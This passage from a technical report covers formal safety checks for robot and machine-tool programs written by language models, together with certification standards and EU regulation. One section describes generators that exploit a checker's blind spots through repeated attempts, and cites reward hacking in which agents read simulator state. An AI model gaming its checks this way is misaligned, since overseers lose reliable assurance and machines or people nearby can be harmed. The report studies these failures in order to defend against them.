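This means A and B are never in the zone together. The combined diagram can be large. Two programs with 100 states each have up to 10,000 joint states, and three such programs have up to a million.

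A different kind of rule, G(A_waits → F A_in), would detect the deadlock. It requires that whenever A is waiting, it enters at some later step (F). However, the proofs by Yang and colleagues apply only to rules whose violation shows up after a finite number of steps. They don't cover this rule, because A might still enter later no matter how long it has waited.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a sequence of verified programs obeys the rules if each program does and the step from one program to the next cannot break them. This holds for rules that compare only neighbouring steps, such as those in their experiments, but not for rules that depend on a longer history of steps.

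For example, suppose a robot that has released a zone must stay out until it claims the zone again. One program ends by releasing the zone. The next moves to a starting position and then enters the zone without claiming it. The second program passes when checked alone because it contains no release, and the step between the programs is harmless, but the sequence breaks the rule. Requiring each program to claim the zone before entering would be safer, because the checker would then reject the second program without having to see the first.

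The team also fine-tuned the language model on 100 programs that had passed the check. On driving tasks, this raised the probability of a compliant program by over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. On two tasks for other robots, the average increase was 30 percent, with 20 programs generated per task. For the driving tasks, one worked example in the prompt was as effective as fine-tuning.

Complying with the rules helps only if the rules are correct. As printed, one of the three driving rules forbids the robot from stopping at a stop sign when no car or pedestrian is in sight, probably because of a stray "not".

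### Contracts for each task

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that generates rules for each task. A language model lists the hazards of a command, and the software matches them to templates written by people. SafeGate then accepts the command, rejects it or asks for more information.

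Each accepted command gets a contract. For a handover, the contract could include an invariant that two arms are never in the shared zone together, and a guard that an arm must hold the zone's lock before it enters. An abort condition, such as a sensor reading that shows the other arm in the zone, would stop the robot immediately.

Before the run, the software works out the state after each action in the plan and checks it against the contract. It does this with Z3, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. If the plan has a machine enter the zone at step 2 but claim the lock at step 3, the check fails and reports the step, the action and the broken condition.

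This check covers only the states before and after each action. If a single action moves an arm from one side of the zone to the other, the arm is outside the zone in both states, so the invariant appears to hold even though the arm passed through it.

In a test with 230 commands, SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe ones and 92.8% of the safe ones. GPT-4o alone also accepted no unsafe commands, but it accepted only 51.8% of the safe ones. SafeGate was worse at handling ambiguous commands. It asked for more information about 28.3% of them, while GPT-4o did so for 91.3%. The test covered only the decision to accept a command. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts on a real robot but report no figures from it and no test with two robots.

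Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, also check generated robot code with an SMT solver, but their language model writes both the specification and the code, so the code passes if the model omits the lock from both.

### The controller that grants the zone

In a factory, the lock often runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC). This computer repeats a short cycle, called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program from top to bottom and sets its outputs. A simple lock for two arms needs four lines:

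```
IF ReqA AND NOT GrantB THEN GrantA := TRUE; END_IF;
IF ReqB AND NOT GrantA THEN GrantB := TRUE; END_IF;
IF NOT ReqA AND ClearA THEN GrantA := FALSE; END_IF;
IF NOT ReqB AND ClearB THEN GrantB := FALSE; END_IF;
```

ReqA is arm A's request for the zone, and ClearA is a sensor signal that A is outside it. If both arms request the zone in the same scan, the first line grants it to A, so the second line does not grant it to B. This solves the problem of two robots both detecting an empty zone. The two grants can never be true together, because both start as false, the program sets each one only while the other is false, and the last two lines only cancel grants.

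Suppose a language model leaves out "AND ClearA". The grants still never overlap, so the program passes a check for overlapping grants. But A loses its grant as soon as it withdraws its request, and B may enter while A is still in the zone. The rule to check should be G(GrantB → ClearA), which means that A is outside the zone whenever B has the grant.

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) was an early system that combined language models with formal checks of PLC code. It returns errors from a compiler and a model checker to the language model, which raised the success rate from 47% to 72%. *SemaPLC* also runs the code with test inputs and discards all earlier results after any edit. Averaged over seven language models, 72.6% of its programs passed a separate formal check, compared with 30.2% for LLM4PLC on the same tasks.

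A program needed to satisfy only 80% of its required properties to pass, so it could pass even if it allowed both arms into the zone at the same time. The formal checker was also inconclusive on all 174 properties it tested in programs with timers. Interlocks often use timers, for instance to raise an alarm when an arm stays in a zone too long. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) mentions a newer tool, ESBMC-PLC+, that models timers scan by scan.

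Coordinating several jobs is much harder for language models than controlling one. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested generated PLC programs in simulated plants. GPT-5.5, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 84% of cases with a single job, but in only 24.5% of cases where independent jobs shared equipment. Programs could run the jobs one after another where the task allowed it, so the need for clever scheduling doesn't fully explain the low score.

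Adding checks during code generation did not reliably help. The team adapted four systems that check their own code, all using GPT-5.5, and compared them with GPT-5.5 alone on the tasks with shared equipment:

| Method | Success in moving devices | Success in handling workpieces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| LLM4PLC | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| Agents4PLC | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| AutoPLC | 12.5% | 31.2% |
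| SemaPLC | 12.5% | 9.8% |

These results come from adapted versions with limited budgets, so the original systems might do better. But one failure shows how a formal check can miss a deadlock. An Agents4PLC program would not release a workpiece until the receiver confirmed having it, but the receiver could confirm only after the release. The properties it was checked against contained the same mistake, so the program passed its formal check and then waited forever.

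### Keeping the motion inside the zone

A lock prevents collisions only if each machine stays in the space it holds. Let K_A(t) be the space that arm A fills at time t, and Z_A(t) the space it may use, which is its own zone plus any shared zone it holds. With the same notation for B, the proof needs three facts:

K_A(t) ⊆ Z_A(t), K_B(t) ⊆ Z_B(t) and Z_A(t) ∩ Z_B(t) = ∅

A correct lock guarantees only the last one. Lee's prover also checks the other two, but only as far as the parser's voxels cover the real motion. Temporal rules and PLC programs contain only signals such as "A is in the zone", so they need a separate geometric proof.

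A signal that depends only on the gripper's position would miss a raised elbow, just as RoboCritics does. In the earlier example, the elbow is 224 mm above the gripper, so it would be 74 mm inside a shared zone that began 150 mm above the gripper.

The methods for checking a whole path can also prove that an arm stays in its zone. LARC's enlarged capsules, for example, would do this if the software treated everything outside the zone as an obstacle. The model of the arm must include whatever it carries. The arm also needs room to stop if the lock is not free. With the braking figures used earlier for a machine moving at 500 mm/s, an arm that checks for the lock only when it reaches the boundary would stop 37.5 mm past it.

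## What safety certification requires of a collision check

A company that wants people to work near a robot arm needs more than a proof that the arm stays in its zone. Machinery law sets safety requirements, and manufacturers usually show compliance by following published standards. For some products, an outside body also reviews the evidence. The closest precedent for a collision check passing such a review comes from SAMS, a German research project on driverless vehicles.

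### The SAMS braking zone

*Guaranteeing Functional Safety* (Täubig, Frese and colleagues, 2012) describes software that calculates the area a vehicle would cover if it braked now. A laser scanner measures the free distance in each direction, and the vehicle has to stop at once if anything is inside the area. The calculation takes less than 0.3 milliseconds, so the software can repeat it as the speed and steering change.

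The installer first measures how far the vehicle travels when it brakes in a straight line, at least once from top speed. For lower speeds, the software interpolates between the measurements. This overestimates the distance, because stopping distance rises faster than speed. For example, a vehicle that needs 1.5 m to stop from 3 m/s needs about 0.375 m from 1.5 m/s, but the software assumes 0.75 m.

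Nobody has to measure braking in a curve. The software instead calculates the speed at which the vehicle, driving straight, would have at least as much kinetic energy:

v_S = √(v² + D²ω²)

Here v is the vehicle's speed, ω is its turning rate in radians per second, and D is the distance from its reference point to its furthest corner. If D is 1 m, v is 1.2 m/s and ω is 0.9 rad/s, then v_S is 1.5 m/s. The software divides the assumed 0.75 m by this speed to get 0.5 s, then adds a reaction time of, say, 0.1 s. For the total of 0.6 s, it allows for 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 m of travel along the curve and a turn of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 radians, or about 31 degrees.

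The software then encloses the arc that each corner of the vehicle follows and takes the smallest convex shape around all the arcs. Because measured speeds are never exact, it does this for the extremes of the possible speeds and adds a margin for the values in between. In simulations of straight driving where the installer had made one braking measurement, the zone was about 39% larger than the area the vehicle covered, compared with 12% larger after two measurements. The extra area causes unnecessary stops but no collisions.

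### What the team proved

The central requirement, written as a short formula, is that every point of the vehicle stays inside the zone while the vehicle brakes. Täubig and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that their C code meets this requirement for any single braking distance and angle. The formula contains nothing about how the code works, so a programmer's mistake is unlikely to appear in both the formula and the code.

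Only 29 of the 39 functions in the code have computer-checked proofs in Isabelle. The function that converts the zone into distances for the laser scanner and the main function that runs all the steps have only paper proofs and tests. The project was running out of time, and the certifier agreed to accept these instead. The braking formula also has only a paper proof, although an Isabelle proof shows that the code calculates it correctly.

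The proofs treat numbers as exact, but a processor rounds them. The team therefore compared the code's results with those of a more precise version. They set an error limit of 1 mm per metre of zone and enlarged the zone by that amount. This limit comes from analysis and tests, so it is less certain than the proved results.

The guarantee also depends on physical assumptions. The vehicle must keep its steering angle while it brakes, and the brakes must work equally well everywhere, which might not be true if there is a patch of oil on the floor. Every speed reading and laser measurement must be within its stated error. The software also treats obstacles as stationary, so the vehicle could hit a person who walks towards it, though probably at a reduced speed. Täubig and colleagues note that this assumption is common in industry, and that detecting and tracking people in a way that could be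 certified would be very difficult.

### What the certifier examined

The certifier, the German inspection company TÜV Süd Rail, assessed the software against IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems. Its auditors reviewed the safety requirements, the derivation of the braking formula and the verification plan, and watched the team verify parts of the code. The team also had to justify its trust in Isabelle, so it cited Isabelle's small logical core, its documentation and an estimated two million hours of use.

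TÜV Süd concluded that the development met the standard's process for safety integrity level 3 and had no safety objections to using the software to calculate the zone. This conclusion doesn't cover any complete vehicle, not even the team's own demonstrator. Whoever installs the software must supply correct sensor data, use a suitable compiler, confirm that the calculation finishes in time and make sure the vehicle stops. A manual lists these duties.

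The work took about 30 person-months, not counting the development of the verification tools. The team asked experienced project managers how much work a conventional approach would take and received two estimates, 12 and 87 person-months.

SAMS is a useful example for checking generated code because its certified part limits the vehicle's motion whatever the navigation software does. Täubig and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for optimisation software, in which engineers verify only a small program that checks the result. However, SAMS uses speeds measured during the motion, while a check made before the code runs relies on a prediction.

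### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

A safety function reduces a risk to people, for example by stopping a robot when someone opens a gate. A dangerous failure leaves it unable to act when needed. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, while ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the two scales correspond as follows:

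| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 |

At the upper limit for PL d, a function that ran day and night would fail dangerously about once in 114 years.

These rates describe hardware, which breaks at random. A software error repeats, so a checker with a rounding error gives the same wrong answer every time it checks the same program. The standards therefore regulate how engineers specify, write and test safety software, with stricter methods for higher levels. IEC 61508 lists formal proof among these methods, and in SAMS proof replaced most of the functional testing. But a proof doesn't produce a failure rate, and even a sound checker has no SIL if it runs on an ordinary office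 computer.

### Rules for robots and milling machines

Industrial robots come under ISO 10218, which has two parts. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers the robot itself, and the second part, also from ISO (2025), covers complete installations. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the responsible committees, explains that the previous edition required PL d for safety-related control functions in general. The new edition gives each function its own default:

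| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazards that a gate or sensor guards against | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Limits speed to 250 mm/s or less | PL d or SIL 2 |

A designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots form their own class and usually need only PL b. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the control-system maker KEBA, gives one option for SIL 2 as fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 258 years.

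None of these functions depends on the robot program being correct. If a language model writes a move at 1,000 mm/s and a technician runs it in reduced-speed mode while standing beside the arm, the safety controller must still keep the speed at or below 250 mm/s. If someone opens the gate during an automatic run, the protective stop must work whatever the program commands next.

The current standard for machining centres is ISO 16090-1. ISO's *Machine tools safety* (2022) focuses on protecting people from contact with moving cutters and fast-moving workpieces. It covers guards, an impact test for them, emergency stops, and limits on spindle speed and axis movement. If the slot program drives the cutter into a clamp, the cutter may shatter, but the enclosure should contain the pieces. The 2022 edition still applies, although the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO 16090-1:2022*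 (2022) shows that a revision is under way.

Manufacturers can't know which programs their customers will run, and operators have always made typing errors, so the enclosure has to protect operators from the crashes that result. A collision check made before the run therefore mainly protects spindles, fixtures and workpieces. It helps people indirectly, by reducing the number of crashes that the guards have to contain. It can't replace a stop function, because it finishes before anyone opens the gate. Collision monitoring on a controller acts during the run, but it also normally serves to protect the machine.

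### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's 2006 Machinery Directive still applies in December 2026. The new Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, as the Northern Ireland Assembly notes in a document on a recent amendment. The regulation's original text gave 14 January, but the EU later corrected the date. In September 2026, the EU recognised the new ISO 10218 under the old directive, so a manufacturer that follows the standard can presume that its robots meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

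*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires control systems to be designed so that logic errors and foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. Designers must either prevent dangerous contact with moving parts or fit guards or protective devices. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space.

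The regulation counts software as a safety component if it is sold separately to perform a safety function and its failure would endanger people. Whether a checker counts therefore depends as much on its purpose as on its method. A checker sold to prevent broken spindles probably would not count, but the same program probably would if the vendor advertised it as a reason to leave out a safety fence.

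In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, that changes the rules for machines in which AI performs a safety function. The European Commission must add requirements for such high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that this should spare manufacturers a second assessment under the EU's AI Act. Its examples of AI with a safety function include autonomous anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people.

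A language model that only writes part programs performs no safety function, so the new requirements may not apply to it. It is harder to predict whether they would apply to a checker, even one based on geometry and algebra, because the amendment's list of AI technologies for assessment bodies includes systems based on search and optimisation. The EU was also considering a further change to the regulation, concerning digitalisation and common specifications (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

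### The case for checking each program

Relying on guards works well when a door separates people from the machine and the machine does only the kinds of job its designers assessed. A robot that shares a bench with people and receives a new program every hour may meet neither condition.

ISO 10218 allows some robots to work without a fence if any contact stays below force and pressure limits. These limits depend on whether the arm can clamp a body part or only push it aside. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" and says that only an application can be validated as collaborative, because safety depends on the task as well as the arm.

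A new program can change that task. Suppose an arm pushes against someone's hand with 100 N. If it is carrying a padded block that touches 1,000 square millimetres of skin, the average pressure is 0.1 N/mm². If the next program has it carry a metal sheet whose edge touches 50 square millimetres, the pressure is 2 N/mm², twenty times as high, even though the force limiter works exactly as before. A path 30 mm above the table can also trap a hand that a path 300 mm above it would only push aside. In these cases the original assessment no longer describes what the robot does, so evidence about each program would help to protect people.

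Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change to a machine can also count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. An ordinary part program would rarely qualify, but a program that gives a robot an entirely new kind of task might.

Assessing every change by hand is expensive. *Automated Safety Verification for Industrial Robots*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, argues that the cost of proving safety can make variable and collaborative applications uneconomic. The institute is developing tools that use generative AI to identify hazards, derive safety requirements, plan tests and draft the safety documents, and it says that human expertise remains indispensable. It gives no figures on how many hazards the tools miss. Missed hazards matter because engineers don't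 design protection against a hazard that nobody has listed.

The two approaches can also work together. ISO 10218 provides for software that limits a robot's motion as a safety function. A checker could prove in advance that a program stays inside an approved zone, and the safety controller could enforce the zone's boundary as the program runs. If the checker were wrong, the controller would stop the arm, provided the boundary left enough room for braking. The checker would then mainly prevent needless stops, and people's safety would not depend on it. But enforcing a boundary doesn't address hazards such as a sharp workpiece, so the task would still need its own assessment.

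### Whether anyone has certified a checker

There appears to be no public record of a certified checker for machine or robot programs written by a language model. SAMS comes closest, but it protects a moving vehicle and doesn't examine programs.

Täubig and colleagues warn against trying to make an existing algorithm safe, so a developer who wanted certification would have to design for it from the start. Certification would also require a hazard analysis, evidence about the development process and a manual of assumptions like the one for SAMS.

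Someone may also edit the program after the check and before the run. The Machinery Regulation requires software and data that are critical to a machine's compliance to be protected against corruption. A certified checker might therefore have to add a digital signature to each program it accepts, so that the controller could refuse to run any other version. The signature would not reveal that the operator had measured a work offset wrongly.

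## Errors that a correct proof does not exclude

A wrong work offset can cause a crash even if the checker and its proof are correct and the program's signature is valid, because the proof then applies to a machine set up differently from the real one. Machine shops have countermeasures for most errors of this kind, mostly ones that don't involve more proof.

### The meaning of the code

The slot program begins with G21 G90 G54 because its other four lines are ambiguous without them. If someone deletes G21 and the last job left the controller in inches, Z-3 becomes a cut 76.2 mm deep. A checker that assumes millimetres would still check a 3 mm cut and prove it safe. A checker should therefore reject any program that moves the tool before setting its own units, distance mode and work offset. It should also reject any word it cannot interpret, because skipping one may change the meaning of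 every later line. Under this rule, Lee's parser would have to reject the slot program, because it cannot interpret the first line or the fourth, which is just X110.

The same letter can also have several meanings. Tormach's *G Code Formatting Reference*, from a maker of milling machines, warns of this for I, J, K, L, P and R. In an arc command, I and J locate the centre. LinuxCNC normally measures them from the start of the arc, but after the command G90.1 it treats them as the centre's coordinates. Suppose the cutter is at X50 Y0 and the next line is a full circle:

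```
G02 X50 Y0 I-50 J0
```

If I-50 J0 is an offset from the start point, X50 Y0, the circle's centre is X0 Y0 and its radius is 50 mm. If the same values are absolute coordinates, the centre is X-50 Y0 and the radius is 100 mm. Both interpretations produce a closed circle, so neither should trigger a controller error, but the second takes the cutter's centre out to X-150 instead of X-50.

The letter H selects an entry in the table of tool lengths. If the spindle holds tool 3, which is 110 mm long, and the program activates entry 4, which is 80 mm, the tip runs 30 mm too low. A checker can catch this by comparing the H number with the loaded tool. *Can I use ChatGPT for generating G-code?* (2026), by CloudNC, the company behind CAM Assist, lists other conventions that vary between machines, including safe tool-change positions and how programs handle arcs and retracts.

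A formal semantics would remove some of this ambiguity. It is a mathematical definition of how each command changes the machine's state. For a move to X with the tool at position p, the rules for absolute and relative mode are

G90: p′ = X, G91: p′ = p + X

Given such a rule for every command, a proof assistant can confirm that a parser follows the definition.

Sottile and Tekriwal, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, have started formalising the semantics of RS-274, the standard behind most G-code. *Basic RS274 Coq and Why3 Semantics Proofs* (2025) contains their proofs for the proof assistant Coq and for Why3, a program verification platform. Their earlier report, *Design and implementation of a verified interpreter for additive manufacturing programs* (2024), describes how they replaced parts of a hand-written toolpath analyser with verified components.

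Their work targets 3D printing. Lee cites their 2025 NASA Formal Methods Symposium paper on the semantics and describes the collision checker as building on such efforts, but the checker's parser has no correctness proof of its own.

*Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (2025) also concerns printers. It defines the meaning of only the straight moves produced by slicers, the programs that turn a 3D model into printer code. It uses the nozzle's diameter and the layer height to convert a program into a set of cuboids, which can reveal faults in the printed shape or differences between two slicers. A semantics for milling would also have to cover tool lengths, arcs and drilling cycles, and there appears to be no verified semantics for a complete milling dialect.

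Even a complete semantics would not guarantee that a particular controller follows it. An engineer can test this by running the same programs through the parser and through the controller with its drives switched off, then comparing the positions. The positions the controller computes are already in the look-ahead buffer that collision monitors read.

### The setup on the machine

No public statistics appear to show how many machine-tool crashes come from setup mistakes, but a single mistake can easily be large enough to cause one. If an operator types X310 instead of X300 for the work offset, the whole path moves 10 mm to the right, and a cutter that should have stopped 6 mm short of a clamp goes 4 mm into it. If someone loads a drill 100 mm long where the tool table lists a cutter 80 mm long, the tip runs 20 mm too low. A clamp may also have moved since someone drew the CAD model.

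Probing the setup catches many of these mistakes. A touch probe is a stylus, held in the spindle, that signals when it meets a surface. Before the first cut, a short program can move the probe to touch the block and every clamp, then compare the measured positions with the checker's model. With the wrong offset above, the left end of the block would appear at X-10 instead of X0. If the model has a clamp whose top is at Z8 and the probe makes contact at Z12, someone has fitted a taller clamp. A tool setter, a similar sensor mounted on the machine, measures the length of each loaded tool and would catch the drill error.

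Probing tests only the points the probe touches, so it can miss a bolt head between two of them. The probe also has to cross the workspace before anyone has confirmed the setup, so it should approach slowly and from above.

Software can detect some offset errors without a probe. If a fixture always sits on the same locating pins, its X offset should stay at about 300 mm. The approval could specify a permitted range, such as 298 to 302 mm, and software at the machine could prevent the program from starting with an X offset of 310 mm.

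CloudNC advises operators to consider an air cut for the first run of generated code, and to reduce the feed where appropriate. In an air cut, the machine runs the program with the tool raised clear of the work. This makes wild moves obvious, but small collisions are harder to see. If the operator raises the slot program by 50 mm, the cutter passes 39 mm above the clamp it would hit in the real cut.

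Stopping after the second line at the proper height is a better test of the offset. The tip should then be 5 mm above the block's top surface, and the edge of the cutter 5 mm to the left of the block. With the 10 mm error, the cutter would overhang the block by 5 mm. An operator can see this without instruments.

Having a language model write the description of the setup would save typing but could introduce mistakes that are harder to notice. Li and colleagues report that 94.4% of the formal planning problems GPT-4o wrote in a test had a solution, but only 24.8% had the correct meaning. Newer models probably do better, but they could still write a valid description of the wrong setup.

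### Adding up the physical errors

Padding can cover errors that have a known limit. Lee's checker takes the padding from the user as a whole number of voxels and does not model acceleration or the lag of the drives, so someone has to work out how much is enough. An illustrative sum for a grid of 1 mm voxels might be:

| Source of error | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Position of the fixture | 0.5 mm |
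| Length of the tool | 0.05 mm |
| Deviation from the programmed path | 0.2 mm |
| Rounding to the grid | 1 mm |
| Total | 1.75 mm |

The padding must therefore be two voxels. With voxels of 0.1 mm, the total falls to 0.85 mm, or nine voxels.

A sound checker needs to add the first three errors directly, for a total of 0.75 mm, because all three may reach their limits at once. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give about 0.54 mm here, but that only reasonably estimates a typical error.

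The allowance for the path also depends on speed. A simple drive moves an axis at a speed proportional to its distance from the commanded position, so at constant speed v the axis lags that position by L = v/k, where k is the drive's gain. On a straight line, two axes with the same gain stay on the path despite the lag. At a right-angled corner, the tool begins to turn before it reaches the corner. At a time 1/k after the commanded position turns the corner, the tool is L/e ≈ 0.37L from both sides of the programmed corner.

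A lag of 1 mm cuts the corner by 0.37 mm, nearly twice the allowance in the table. At half the speed, the error is 0.18 mm, which is within the allowance. A checker that uses a fixed allowance therefore also needs a speed limit for corners. Many controllers compensate for the lag, but the limit should come from measurements on the machine.

The cutter bends too. A rod held at one end and pushed sideways at the other with force F moves by

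δ = FL³/(3EI), with I = πd⁴/64

where L is now the free length, d the diameter and E the stiffness of the material. For a carbide rod 10 mm thick and 50 mm long, with E = 600,000 N/mm², a force of 200 N gives about 0.03 mm. At 100 mm long, the same rod bends eight times as far, or 0.23 mm, which alone exceeds the path allowance. A real cutter has grooves and bends more.

Padding the cutter enough to cover a 10 mm offset error would make the checker reject ordinary jobs. With 10 mm of padding on every side, the checker treats a 10 mm cutter as 30 mm wide. If the jaws of a vice end 8 mm below the top of a block, a 3 mm deep cut across the whole top passes 5 mm above them, but the checker would report a collision. Padding is suitable for small errors that are always present, but a blunder such as a wrong offset has to be found by measuring.

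A tool that breaks or a part that slips can also make the model wrong during a run. If a roughing cutter snaps halfway through a pocket, the program carries on, and the model records the whole pocket as empty. The next tool may then make a fast move into solid metal. Measuring each tool after use would reveal the break before the next tool starts, and probing the part again between operations would reveal a slip.

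A monitor on the spindle motor can react sooner, because the load changes when a tool breaks or hits something, but its alarms have to be reliable. Li and colleagues describe a study of failure monitors for robots controlled by neural networks. Even a detector that caught every failure instantly would do more harm than good if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 2% to 3%, because of the needless resets. A real monitor with a 7.25% false-alarm rate did worse than never intervening. A shop could accept a higher rate, because a wrecked spindle costs far more than a failed robot task, but it would still have to weigh needless stops against prevented damage.

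### Changes after the check

Operators edit programs at the machine for good reasons, such as slowing a cut that makes the tool vibrate. The digital signature suggested earlier for certified checkers would force a new check after any edit, because it binds the approval to the exact file. The software computes a hash, a short number that depends on every character, and signs it with a secret key. Before the run, the controller, or the server that sends it programs, recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. Changing Z-3 to Z-30 changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible.

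The hash must also cover everything else the proof used. If it covers only the main file, someone can alter a subroutine without invalidating the approval. The signed record should include the subroutines, the fixture model, the tool table and the corner-rounding settings. For quantities that the operator measures later, the record can give permitted ranges, as it does for the offset.

Restarting a program partway through can cause a crash even when the file is unchanged. For example, an operator might stop the slot program during its fourth line, type G00 Z50 to lift the cutter and clear away chips, then type G00 Z-3 to lower it and restart at the fourth line. That line contains only X110, and G00 is now in force, so the cutter crosses the remaining metal at full speed.

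When a program is restarted partway through, some controllers restore the modes by reading the earlier lines without moving the machine. They still have to move the tool to the restart point, and no checker has examined that move. The safest approach is to check the restart as a new program, using the current position, modes and remaining stock. A simpler rule would allow restarts only at tool changes, provided the program sets all its modes again there and begins from a safe height.

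### Faults in the checker

The best evidence on how verified software fails comes from another field. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. These systems keep data consistent across several computers. The team found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered:

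| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to networks and disks | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications and their tests | 2 |

Two of the bugs in the tools could let incorrect programs pass verification. One bug in the connecting code came from assuming that a single network read returns a whole request, so the server crashed when only part of a request had arrived. A parser that receives G-code over a network could similarly check a move to X11 when the full line specifies X110.

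The three systems were research prototypes, so the exact proportions may not carry over. But the proofs clearly helped, because the same team found many protocol bugs in unverified systems, even mature ones. The bugs typically occurred in parts only a few hundred lines long, so testing those parts thoroughly is practical. The team's own test software could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

In a collision checker, the corresponding parts are the parser, the CAD import, the geometry library and the code that reports the verdict. Several faults in Lee's design are in the parser and the CAD import. The faulty G01 rule is in the logic itself, but no proof assistant has checked that logic.

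Checkers without proofs can be much worse. Li and colleagues report an audit of seven robot benchmarks that found 22 bugs in the software used to run and score tasks. One success check counted a bottle that the robot had knocked off the table as placed in a bin. Other bugs lowered scores, and after the corrections, one method's success rate on a set of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%.

Developers can test a checker by giving it programs it must reject, for example by moving the clamp in the model into the path of a program it has accepted. They should also design it to fail safely, as Fonseca and colleagues recommend for verifiers. If a geometry library cannot handle an awkward shape, it may return an empty overlap, which is the same result it gives when there is no collision. The software should release a program only after the checker explicitly returns "safe", and treat a crash, a timeout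 or a failed calculation as a rejection. A second checker built on a different library would help catch errors that the first one's tests miss.

### Trying until something passes

A language model that keeps revising a program until the checker accepts it can turn a rare blind spot into a common cause of failure. Let g be the share of the model's programs that are good, and h the share with a fault the checker cannot detect. If every attempt is independent, the share of accepted programs that are faulty is

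h/(g + h)

On an easy job, where each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and accepted (g) and a 1% chance of being faulty and accepted (h), about 2% of accepted programs are faulty. On a hard job where g and h are both 1%, half of them are. A single attempt at the hard job has a 1% chance of sending a faulty program to the machine, because the checker usually rejects the attempt. If the model is allowed up to 20 attempts, that chance is about 17%, and it approaches 50% as the limit rises.

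Giving the checker's collision reports back to the model can increase the proportion of remaining faults that the checker can't detect, because each correction removes a detectable fault and may leave an undetectable one. Suppose the checker tests only the cutter and reports a collision with a tall clamp. The model moves the cut until the cutter just clears the clamp, but the tool holder, which extends 15 mm further than the cutter, hits it.

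Most measurements of this effect come from learned judges, which are neural networks that decide from images whether a robot has succeeded. Li and colleagues cite a study in which training a robot policy against such a judge increased the rate of failures where the robot handled the wrong object by 10.9 percentage points. These judges are unreliable even before a policy is trained against them. On one test of robot manipulation, the best of 13 judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

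Fixed rules can have the same problem. In BIRD, a benchmark of automatically designed rewards, nine policies for walking and crawling scored more than 75% of the reference reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another system, a coding agent could run the success test while it worked, and the researchers disqualified two of its solutions for reading the simulator's internal state or searching exhaustively.

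None of these results concerns a formal collision checker. A sound checker never accepts code that causes a collision in its model, so a generator has fewer errors to exploit and the effect may be smaller. But anything the model omits goes unchecked on every attempt.

The best protection is a separate final check whose findings never go back to the language model. A full machine simulator could do this, with a person examining any program it rejects. If the model could also keep revising its code in response to the simulator's findings, the check would no longer be independent. The software should also record the number of attempts, since a program accepted on the fortieth attempt deserves a closer look than one accepted on the first.

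### Can anyone prove things about the physical world?

AI safety researchers also disagree more broadly about how much a proof about a model establishes about the real system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. The proposal's best argument is that a proof covers every situation in the model, not only those someone has tested, and doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works.

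In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs establish facts about symbols, which only ever approximate the physical world. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, he argues that nobody can model the relevant processes or measure their starting conditions in enough detail. Someone who receives a proof about a physical system can check the mathematics on a computer, but has to inspect the system to know whether the mathematics applies.

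Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that a guarantee holds only relative to a model, but maintains that it can still be valuable. So she and the critics disagree mainly about how good a model one can get, and for which problems.

Machining is close to the best case for Dalrymple's side. The workspace is a closed box, often less than a metre across, containing a few rigid bodies of known shape. The property to be proved, that nothing collides, is simple, so the model can leave out almost everything about how metal behaves. A crude model is enough if it errs on the safe side, as it does with the 1.75 mm of padding. A probe can measure the important starting conditions in minutes.

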